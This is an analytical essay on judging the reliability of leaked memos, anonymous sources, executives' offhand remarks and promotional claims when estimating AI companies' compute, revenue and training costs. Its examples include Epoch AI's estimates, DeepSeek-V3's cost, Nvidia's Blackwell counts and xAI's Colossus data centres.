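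Anthropic may also have paid less, because much of its fleet consisted of Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Epoch also suggested that power efficiency might differ. It estimates that a megawatt of Trainium2 chips provides about 754 H100-equivalents, compared with 977 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. That lowers Anthropic's computing power relative to its electricity use, but not by enough to close the gap. Epoch's final estimates are 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI, a ratio of 68 percent. Lastly, Epoch suggested that people might have calculated the power figure and the cloud bill in significantly different ways.

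Epoch based its estimate of Anthropic's capacity on the memo but allowed for more error, because OpenAI was describing another company and might be biased. The extra allowance is fairly modest. The top of Epoch's 90 percent range for Anthropic, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, is 1.9 times the bottom, compared with 1.6 times for OpenAI, which had disclosed its own capacity and has a range of 1.44 to 2.29 GW. If Anthropic had 42 percent of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, it had 0.8 GW, which is below Epoch's range. In effect, Epoch decided that the memo was closer to the truth and that the low spending had some ordinary explanation.

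That was probably the right decision. Epoch estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, had over 0.6 GW of Trainium2 capacity in late 2025. A total of 0.8 GW would leave less than 0.2 GW for the rest of Anthropic's compute, including all the Nvidia and Google chips it rented. The campus is good evidence against 0.8 GW, but it is about as consistent with 1.1 GW or 1.6 GW as with 1.4 GW.

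OpenAI's motive makes the memo slightly more credible. A company trying to show investors a large lead has more reason to understate its rival's compute than to overstate it, yet the memo's figure is higher than the spending data would suggest. The argument is limited, because OpenAI was mostly emphasizing the lead it expected in 2027, and a generous figure for its rival in 2025 would have done little harm to its pitch.

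The memo's 1.4 GW figure is still an estimate rather than ground truth, because OpenAI did not have Anthropic's records, as far as anyone knows. The memo would give some support to an outsider who had independently estimated 1.4 GW, since a well-informed competitor had reached the same figure.

### Unnamed sources and OpenAI's $70 billion

Many leaked figures come without a document. In March 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion, citing one person familiar with the figure. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the number and said Reuters could not verify it. Readers can't tell whether the person worked in OpenAI's finance department or had heard the figure from an investor.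 The same report gave $21.4 billion for the end of 2025, which fits Friar's public statement that the company had passed $20 billion. This makes the source slightly more credible but doesn't confirm the $25 billion figure.

Researchers sometimes work backwards from a company's revenue to estimate its compute, as Epoch did to estimate Anthropic's inference spending. An error in the revenue figure can therefore cause an error in the compute estimate.

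On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing "sources familiar with the financials". Nine days later, Mills (2026) gave the figure as $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, OpenAI had indicated both figures to investors at separate events.

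The difference lay mainly in sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Anthropic's model, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so OpenAI used Anthropic's method to calculate the $70 billion figure. The first story gave that figure without explaining how it was calculated. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI shares fell when the lower figure came out.

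In April, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, had already complained to employees that Anthropic used an "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) described the accounting difference at the start of September, when OpenAI said it was on track to exceed $40 billion.

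A simple calculation would also have given reason to doubt the figure. Mills's sources said that annualized revenue had grown by more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter, which implies a starting point of about $41 billion. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. Rapid growth could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. If annualized revenue had instead reached $50 billion, the same growth rate would imply a starting point of about $29 billion, which is much closer to the second-quarter figure.

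Someone who had used the $70 billion to estimate inference spending would have overestimated it by $12 billion a year, entirely because of the definition. At the 40 percent gross margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, serving customers would cost $42 billion a year on the higher figure and $30 billion on the lower.

Compute counts have a similar ambiguity. Anthropic pays for the computing that cloud partners use to sell its models, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the computing Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, so Epoch leaves that out. Epoch says this choice could change its estimates for the two companies by around 10 to 25 percent.

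A leaked total can also be right while the conclusions drawn from it are wrong. Epoch relied on a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million out of partner sales in 2025, or 8 percent of its revenue, and that it gave them around half of its gross margin on those sales. Epoch assumed a margin of 40 to 80 percent, which would leave partners with 20 to 40 percent of each sale, and concluded that they brought in only 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue. Reuters later calculated that partners kept about 16 percent and accounted for half of revenue. That also works out to 8 percent of revenue, so the leaked total looks sound, but Epoch's estimate of how much revenue partners brought in was too low by about a factor of two. Epoch had put the compute behind those sales at roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total. With Reuters's figures it would be closer to 20 percent,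 assuming that partner sales need as much compute per dollar as direct ones.

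## Offhand remarks by executives and analysts

Executives sometimes mention a cost or a chip count in an interview, an essay or a post. Unlike with an anonymous source, readers know who the speaker is and can judge whether they would know the figure. The head of a company that trained a model can look up what it cost. But people who speak casually tend to round and rarely explain what the figure includes, and outsiders usually can't ask them to clarify. Outsiders then guess the missing details, and their estimate may depend more on those guesses than on the remark.

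### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and many people concluded that DeepSeek could do for about $6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train (I won't give an exact number)". He added that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier, roughly in early 2024.

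Amodei gave only a rough cost. To convert it into FLOP, an outsider also needs the price per chip-hour, the chip's rated speed and its utilization.

| Assumption | Low case | High case | High case relative to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $40 million | $80 million | 2x |
| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 | 2x |
| Utilization | 30 percent | 50 percent | 1.7x |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit, 1e15 operations a second | 8-bit, 2e15 operations a second | 2x |
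| **Training compute** | **1.1e25 FLOP** | **1.4e26 FLOP** | **13x** |

Most of the range's width comes from converting dollars to FLOP. If Amodei had said exactly $50 million, the other three assumptions would still leave a range of 1.4e25 to 9.0e25 FLOP. But the four assumptions are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they are independent and each pair of values is a 90 percent range, the combined range narrows to about 2e25 to 8e25 FLOP.

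Epoch AI used a somewhat narrower price range in its model of Anthropic's chip use. It assumed that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, since one-year rentals had fallen to the low $2s and the company probably got discounts. With those prices, the extremes become 1.7e25 and 1.9e26.

The phrase "cost to train" is also ambiguous. Amodei distinguished the cost of training one model from a company's total research spending, which rules out the broadest reading, but he did not say whether he included abandoned runs or later fine-tuning. Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million is ambiguous in the same way.

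Epoch's benchmark-based estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 3.6e25 FLOP, which is inside the range in the table. It would have fallen outside only if it had been less than a third as large or more than four times as large. Benchmark imputation is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate with a typical error would also have fallen inside the range.

Even a random guess had a good chance of agreeing with the remark. Someone who knew only that this was a leading model of 2024 and picked a value at random, on a logarithmic scale, between 5e24 and 5e26 would have landed inside the range 56 percent of the time. A perfect method would land there every time, so agreement with the remark improves the odds in favor of the method by a factor of at most 1.8.

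The remark was much better evidence against the rumors that the model had cost billions. A cost of $1 billion would imply 2.7e26 FLOP even under the low-case assumptions, well above what a few tens of millions of dollars could buy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treated the remark mainly as a correction of those rumors.

Amodei had a motive to give a low figure. He was arguing that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what the industry's usual progress would predict, and a cheap Sonnet made DeepSeek's advantage look smaller. A cost of $40 million to $80 million is only about 7 to 13 times DeepSeek's $6 million. His figure isn't necessarily false, but he could have lowered it by choosing a narrow definition of cost.

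Epoch AI used the similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to arrive at an estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP, which is close to the middle of its range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 on a logarithmic scale. Its list shows slightly less compute for this model than for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch used different methods for the two models, so the difference is not evidence that Anthropic cut back on compute.

People can also drop the range when they reuse the number. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a leading model that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The central figure is 1.6 times Epoch's GPT-4 estimate, but the range extends to 4.8 times, so the remark alone can't establish Epoch's claim, though the claim is probably right.

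### Executives talking about other companies

Executives know their own company's figures, but what they say about a competitor may come from the news. Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had "50,000 H100's", then corrected himself in a footnote to his essay, calling the claim a "subtly incorrect summary of the reporting". SemiAnalysis had reported 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, and Amodei had assumed they were all H100s.

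Amodei thought the correction did not change much. That may be true for his argument about DeepSeek's spending, but the correction could matter a lot for an estimate of computing power. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, has only about 15 percent of the H100's rated speed. If half the 50,000 chips were H20s, the fleet would amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Someone who heard the interviews might also have counted Amodei as a second source for SemiAnalysis's number, when he was only repeating it.

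### How remarks became inputs

Epoch AI has used several remarks of this kind in its estimates, with very different allowances for error.

| Remark | What Epoch estimated with it | Range Epoch gave |
|---|---|---|
| Stated training cost of Mistral Large | The model's training compute, 1.1e25 FLOP | None; marked "low-precision" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" | The model's training compute, 3.4e25 FLOP | 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP |
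| About half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud | Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips | 45 to 55 percent for Cloud |
| Recommender systems use 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs | The share of Meta's chips available to its AI lab | 33 to 80 percent for the lab |

For Mistral Large, Epoch took its rental prices from Scaleway, a French cloud provider. Epoch's estimate is only 10 percent above the EU's 1e25 threshold. If Mistral paid 20 percent more per hour than Epoch assumed, the estimate falls to 9.2e24, and if it paid 20 percent less, the estimate rises to 1.4e25. A list price from a supplier that Mistral may not have used can't settle the model's legal status. A low cost also suited Mistral's pitch to customers and investors. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The 9-Month-Old AI Startup Challenging Silicon Valley’s Giants*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur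 Mensch, doesn't think enormous scale is essential.

#### Half of Google's compute

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, is in a position to know how Google divides its compute. Epoch AI relied on a report of a conference where she said that Google "expected to allocate around half of its computing capacity to Cloud" in 2025. On an earnings call in February 2026, Alphabet said that Cloud would get "just over half of our ML compute" that year.

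Epoch treated the first statement as a description of what happened in 2025, although the word "expected" suggests it may have been a plan. Epoch also noted that the split could be measured in electrical power, dollars, raw computing speed or something else. Because Google has both its own chips and Nvidia's, the split could differ depending on the measure. A range of 45 to 55 percent allows for rounding but probably not for all of these uncertainties.

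The exact split has little effect on Epoch's estimate of the compute that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had at the end of 2025. Some of DeepMind's work falls under Google Cloud, which sells access to the lab's Gemini models. Epoch guessed that DeepMind accounted for 35 percent of Cloud's compute and 57 percent of the rest. If Cloud has half of the total, DeepMind's overall share is 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 57 = 46 percent. DeepMind's share would be 48 percent if Cloud has 40 percent of the total, and 44 percent if Cloud has 60 percent.

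The two guesses matter far more. Raising DeepMind's share of Cloud's compute from 20 to 60 percent, the range Epoch considered plausible, raises its overall share from about 39 to 59 percent. Epoch's final estimate was 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Ashkenazi's remark is the most certain part of the calculation, but it does little to narrow that range.

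The remark conflicts with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind's training used roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute. If Cloud used half, only about 10 percent would remain for everything else, including Google's own consumer chatbots, advertising and search. Epoch noted the conflict but couldn't resolve it. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the two percentages measure different things.

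#### Meta's recommender systems

Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. To estimate how much compute was left for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI lab, Epoch considered claims by industry commentators in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. Epoch described these claims as "off-hand remarks on a podcast". If recommenders did use that share, at most 40 to 50 percent of the GPUs would be left for the lab.

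Epoch instead gave the lab's share a 90 percent range of 33 to 80 percent, with a median just above half, and called its choice "pretty rough". SemiAnalysis had also modeled about half of Meta's new compute in 2025 as going to the lab. The wide range seems right for evidence of this quality, particularly because a share of GPUs can differ from a share of compute. If the recommenders mostly ran on older chips, they could use 55 percent of the GPUs but much less than 55 percent of the computing power.

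Meta's own statements were of limited use for estimating how much of its AI spending goes to recommenders. In early 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes recommenders but also spending unrelated to AI. In Epoch's example, 70 percent of Meta's capital spending goes to AI and 51 percent goes to the core business. If the 30 percent that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business, that leaves 21 percent of capital spending for recommenders, which is 30 percent of the AI spending.

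Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch didn't use the remark because it doesn't know whom Meta counts as a researcher or which compute Zuckerberg meant.

### The 100-trillion-parameter rumor

In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced a system that could run models with 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that the model would not be ready for several years (Knight, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, 2021).

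GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so this would have been about 570 times as many. If OpenAI had used every parameter for every token, and had trained on only the 300 billion tokens it used for GPT-3, the run would have taken 1.8e26 FLOP, almost nine times Epoch's later estimate for GPT-4.

Feldman did have some access to OpenAI, whose engineers had talked to Cerebras and whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in it. But he was passing on what he had heard about a model that did not exist yet, and he was selling hardware for models of that size. In its announcement, Cerebras (2021) also compared its system with the human brain, which has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Feldman may have misunderstood a conversation about long-term ambitions, though nobody who wasn't part of it can tell whether he did.

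Alberto Romero, a technology writer, published an article the next month under a headline stating that GPT-4 "Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters". He later described in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* how Feldman's caveats had disappeared. The headline omitted "about", and "several years" became "a few years". Romero came to think the long delay should have been a warning, since Feldman might have meant a later model.

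Altman contradicted the figure of 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4 within weeks, at an online meeting with about 250 people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he said that OpenAI was not aiming for that many, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. This account came from one attendee's notes, and there was no recording. The notes were taken down at Altman's request, and another attendee complained that they misrepresented him.

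The rumor continued to circulate after the denial. Romero did not publish a correction until April 2022, and charts showing a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4 spread most widely after ChatGPT came out that November. Two posts of these charts had about 5 million views in total.

In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman whether one of the charts was accurate, and he answered "No", according to the machine transcript of StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023). Neither of them mentioned a number of parameters. Futurism reported that he called the 100-trillion claim "complete bullshit". The Hindu described the chart as a comparison of training data instead of parameters, so anyone who read only its account would have misunderstood what Altman was denying.

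### What denials and silence show

Altman's denial was good evidence that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters, because he knew OpenAI's plans and Feldman had only heard about them. It was much weaker evidence about GPT-4's actual size. The denial was consistent with 200 billion, 2 trillion or 20 trillion parameters, so it would hardly have changed a careful estimate.

The other predictions in the 2021 notes did less well. According to the notes, GPT-4 would handle only text and would not be much larger than GPT-3. The finished model also accepted images, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang later showed a slide of a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which suggests a tenfold increase in size. OpenAI may have changed its plans, or the notes may have been inaccurate. Either way, an honest remark about a future model can be a poor guide to the model the company releases.

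Denials can serve the speaker's interests too. Fortune (2023) interpreted Altman's remarks as an attempt to lower expectations before GPT-4's release, and Futurism raised a similar possibility. That motive is a reason to doubt a vague statement that people would be disappointed, but a weaker reason to doubt a flat "no" about a specific number, since OpenAI would have looked foolish if it had then released a model of that size.

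The exact wording of a denial matters. In April 2023, after an open letter claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, Altman said, "We are not and we won’t be for some time." BigDATAwire (2023) reported that he also mentioned "other things on top of GPT-4" without explaining them, so he had not denied that OpenAI was training other models. OpenAI could also give the name "GPT-5" to any model it liked, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5. The denial was decent evidence that no run under that name was in progress, but outsiders could learn little from it about how much compute OpenAI was using.

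Dario Amodei denied rumors that Anthropic had used a larger, unreleased model to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that the training had not "involved a larger or more expensive model" in any way. Researchers who believe him can largely avoid the question of whether to count a larger model's compute as part of Sonnet's.

A refusal to comment is neither a denial nor a confirmation. In the StrictlyVC interview, Altman readily rejected the chart but would not discuss reports that Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into Bing and Office. Microsoft announced both integrations within about two months, but his refusal was not good evidence that the reports were true. He said he would not discuss another company's product plans, so he might well have refused to discuss a false report about Microsoft too.

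An executive's silence about a rumor is stronger evidence that the rumor is true when the executive usually denies false ones. For example, if a rumor has a 20 percent chance of being true and the executive never denies true rumors, silence raises the probability to 38 percent when the executive denies 60 percent of false rumors, but only to 22 percent when the executive denies 10 percent of them. Companies that keep their models' size and compute secret are usually closer to the second case, so Google's refusal to comment on PaLM 2's leaked parameter count was very weak evidence that the count was correct.

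## Promotional claims about chips, cost and scale

A promotional claim is a number stated publicly by someone who benefits if people believe it. The number may still be accurate. A training cost in a technical paper and a chip count in a chief executive's keynote can both be promotional claims.

Companies often benefit from a high figure. Nvidia wants investors to see fast-growing sales, and xAI wants investors and recruits to see a huge data centre. But a developer that sells itself on efficiency, like Mistral or DeepSeek, benefits from a low figure, as does one whose model is close to the EU's 1e25 FLOP threshold. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, has both incentives, because it gains from showing investors that its data centres are enormous and that it built them cheaply.

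Knowing which way a claim is likely to be biased makes it more useful. If the speaker wants a number to look large, the true value is unlikely to be much larger, so the claim works fairly well as an upper bound. A cost from a company selling efficiency works better as a lower bound. The distance between the bound and the true value is harder to estimate. It often comes from the unit, the date or what the speaker left out, rather than from a lie.

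### What Nvidia counts as a GPU

On 28 October 2025 Jensen Huang told an audience in Washington that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwells, the generation of chips after the H100's. He was counting dies, or pieces of silicon. Each Blackwell chip is a package of two dies that work as one processor, so Nvidia had shipped three million chips in the usual sense. According to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Huang said that each Blackwell "has two GPUs in it in one large package". Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites small print on his slide to the same effect.

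Counting dies instead of packages made the new generation's growth look larger. Huang compared 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell) with 4 million from Hopper, the H100's generation. He counted each die as a GPU, and the newer packages have two dies each while Hopper's have one, so there were five times as many dies but only two and a half times as many packages. Expected sales revenue did grow about fivefold, from $100 billion to $500 billion.

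In the same speech, he also counted GPUs by package, saying that an NVLink 72 rack has 72. Counted by die, it has 144. In March 2025, Nvidia planned to count dies from Rubin onwards and call the first Rubin rack NVL144. SemiAnalysis noticed the change then and expected it to be "annoying for everyone to understand". CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that Nvidia later went back to the name NVL72, which counts packages.

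Mixing up the units greatly changes an estimate of the world's chips. Epoch's figures for xAI's data centres imply that one Blackwell package equals about 2.5 H100s.

| Reading of "six million" | Blackwell packages | H100-equivalents | Compared with Epoch's own estimate of 2.54 million packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages (wrong) | 6 million | 15.2 million | 2.4x as many |
| Dies (right) | 3 million | 7.6 million | 1.2x as many |

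On the wrong reading, Blackwells alone would have matched the world's total stock of AI compute, which Epoch AI estimated at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Anyone who used that reading to check Epoch's estimate would have concluded that it was far too low.

When Huang's figure is read correctly, Epoch AI's count is about 15 percent below it. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because 2.5 million packages would be 5 million dies, and Epoch reasoned that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up. Epoch may have set its prices slightly too high or attributed too much of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, for which it counted 4.3 million chips to Huang's 4 million. Comparing the two counts is a reasonable check, since Epoch started from revenue and Huang from shipments. But both rely on figures from Nvidia, and Epoch based its Blackwell price partly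 on Huang's own statement in 2024 that one would cost "30, 40 thousand dollars".

Details like the unit disappear quickly in news reports. The summary above the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* described the six million as units Nvidia still expected to ship over Blackwell's first five quarters. Huang had said Nvidia had already shipped them, in fewer than four quarters, and had explained the double counting. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported the 20 million as a number of GPUs.

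### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied the measured chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
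| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU-hours are better evidence than the dollars. DeepSeek ran V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $2 an hour is an assumed rate, and at $1.50 to $2.50 an hour the same run would have cost $4.2 million to $7.0 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict that V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. It predicted a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumed a lower price for computing.

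Counting operations gives a similar answer. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3e24 FLOP. Finishing in 2.664 million chip-hours required about 34 percent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, where the chips are rated twice as fast, so the run needed an even smaller share of their rated speed. Both checks take the model's size from DeepSeek, but they make it unlikely that the company hid a large part of the final run.

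DeepSeek also said the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation, researchers remove one component to see how much it contributes.) The figure presumably also excludes the cost of a teacher model. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1 models, and the $10,000 for post-training can hardly include the cost of creating that model.

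The excluded research could easily have cost several times as much as the final run. Epoch AI estimated that the final run took about 10 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and 12 percent at Z.ai. At those shares, DeepSeek's total would be $45 million to $58 million, though its real share may be quite different. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for the final run was probably right, but it was misleading to compare it with an American company's whole research budget, as many people did in January 2025.

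The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an openly documented model, criticises single dollar figures of this kind and uses DeepSeek's as its example. For one stage of fine-tuning, Olmo's developers tested four learning rates (settings for how strongly each step changes the model), each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. A developer who counted only the winning setting would report about 9,000 GPU-hours for the same work.

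Tables of training costs can make the problem worse by listing figures that cover different things side by side. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. The table labels the second figure as the cost of reinforcement learning only, but it also shows that MiniMax pretrained the model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, without giving the cost. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that pretraining would have cost about $3.4 million, over six times the listed figure.

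SpaceX's building costs have the same problem. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that a draft of the company's S-1 had put the first two clusters at its Colossus 2 data centre at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure before the public filing. At about 430 megawatts, the clusters would have cost $1.2 billion. Morningstar compared this with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute and concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of those clusters at $18.6 billion, so the draft figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. With chips included, the payments would take about 15 months to cover the cost.

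### Chips announced, installed and running together

A company can announce chips long before it installs them, and it can install them before it has enough power and cooling to run them all. Chips that are running may not all be working on the same training run. Announcements often omit both the number of chips installed, which is needed to estimate a company's chip stock, and the number used in a training run, which is needed to estimate that run's compute.

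xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, shows how far these numbers can drift apart. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates 200,000 chips to 17 February 2025, partly because Musk had said they would be online around then. On the same day, xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". This could mean one enormous job or several smaller ones, so it doesn't establish that 150,000 chips ever trained one model together. That autumn xAI replaced some of the cooling equipment, and Epoch's estimate of working capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, though the idle chips were presumably still in their racks.

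The difference was much greater at Colossus 2. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that it was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch found from satellite images that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. That was far too little for the 550,000 Blackwell chips associated with the claim.

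A gigawatt figure can cover the computing equipment alone or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts whole-site power at around 1.3 times equipment power. The table applies that ratio to the equipment figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Date | Computing equipment | Whole site, approximately | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 239 MW | 310 MW | 278,000 |
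| April 2026 | 490 MW | 640 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,230 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,990 MW | 1,824,000 |

Musk's claim of one gigawatt was therefore about three times too high in January, on the more generous reading, and became true between early April and mid-June. The site had not reached his figure of 1.5 gigawatts by mid-June. Epoch was also too optimistic in 2025, when it projected that the site would pass one gigawatt in February.

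SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended securities filing, uses the looser phrase "gigawatt-scale", which it defines as facilities "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more. Colossus 2 could have met that definition in January with three-quarters of its equipment missing. But Musk had called the cluster operational, so meeting that definition would not make his post accurate.

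Reports can also repeat a planned chip count as if the chips were already installed. In mid-2026 Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* (2026) stated that Colossus 2 "currently" had over 550,000 GPUs. Epoch's June estimate implies about 440,000. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* added up the chips in SpaceX's filings and got about 540,000 for both Colossus sites, including at least 220,000 that the filings listed as planned. An estimate of a January training run based on 550,000 chips would have been five times too high, because the site had only about 110,000 then.

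The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on the company's word. The images show construction and cooling equipment but not chips, and SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes that a building is usually ready some time before its GPUs are. To count chips, Epoch also uses Musk's posts and SpaceX's filings, so its counts for Colossus are only partly independent of the company. Even so, a claim of far more chips than the cooling could support would stand out, as one did in January.

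### What "high-precision" means for Grok

xAI's statements also feed into estimates of training compute. Epoch AI gives 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok-2 and 4.6e26 for Grok-3, based on training time, available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. It labels both estimates "High-precision".

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quoted Musk as saying that Grok-3's pretraining had used "10X more compute than Grok 2". Ten times Epoch's figure for Grok-2 is 3.0e26, about a third less than Epoch's figure for Grok-3. Musk may have been rounding, or Epoch's total may cover more than pretraining. R&D World instead applied the factor of ten, or perhaps fifteen, to the power of Colossus compared with xAI's previous supercomputer, which is a different quantity from training compute.

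R&D World also reported that Grok-3 took around 200 million GPU-hours. At a typical utilization of 30 to 50 percent, that is 2.2e26 to 3.6e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as much in 8-bit. Epoch's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP is comfortably consistent with the reported GPU-hours only if xAI used 8-bit for much of the training. By Epoch's timeline, Colossus had 100,000 chips from early September 2024 until Grok-3's release in February 2025. That allows up to about 400 million GPU-hours, so the amount of hardware doesn't settle the question.

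The "High-precision" label presumably describes the calculation. Epoch labels its GPT-4 estimate, which relies on secondhand reports, "Low-precision". The information for Grok came from xAI, so fewer inputs were missing. The distinction is sensible as long as readers don't take the label to mean that xAI's numbers are accurate. If xAI overstated both its chip count and its training time by 25 percent, the estimate would be 56 percent too high, and the calculation would look just as precise. Satellite images can at least partly verify the chip count, but not the length of a run or the utilization.

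Epoch AI was more cautious about Grok-4, whose compute it estimated by scaling up from Grok-3. It wrote that its figures rested largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague", and warned of significant uncertainty. The Grok-3 estimate is probably not much firmer, since it relies on the same company's statements. A separate label for who supplied the inputs would make this clear.

The uncertainty is easy to overlook in figures derived from the compute estimate. Epoch estimated that training Grok-4 took 246 million H100-hours, and used that figure to calculate a training cost of $490 million, electricity use of 310 gigawatt-hours and water use of about 750 million litres. It assumed a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, a range that changes the cost by only about 15 percent. If xAI's statements led Epoch to overestimate the hours by 50 percent, the cost, electricity and water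 figures are also 50 percent too high.

Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. Epoch AI identified Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP, and the model would fall below that line only if the estimate were more than 4.6 times too high. The estimate for Grok-2 is only three times the EU's 1e25 threshold.

### X's 600 million users

Few promotional claims from Musk's companies can be checked against a later official figure, which makes it hard to set a standard discount for them. One that can be checked is the user count of the social network X, which xAI acquired in March 2025. X had repeatedly claimed 600 million monthly users over about two years. Social Media Today (2026) reported that SpaceX's S-1 gave about 550 million for March 2026 and 520 million for December 2025. The claim was therefore 9 percent above the March figure and 15 percent above the December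 one.

Even this simple comparison is uncertain, because the two figures may count different people. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes the 550 million to SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes the chatbot Grok. According to the amended filing's glossary, the count includes people who used either X or Grok, counts anyone who used both only once, and excludes people without an account. Grok had about 117 million monthly users, and if none of them had used X, X alone would have had only 433 million. But if X's 600 million included visitors without accounts, that figure could have been correct under its own definition. SpaceX also describes its count as an estimate.

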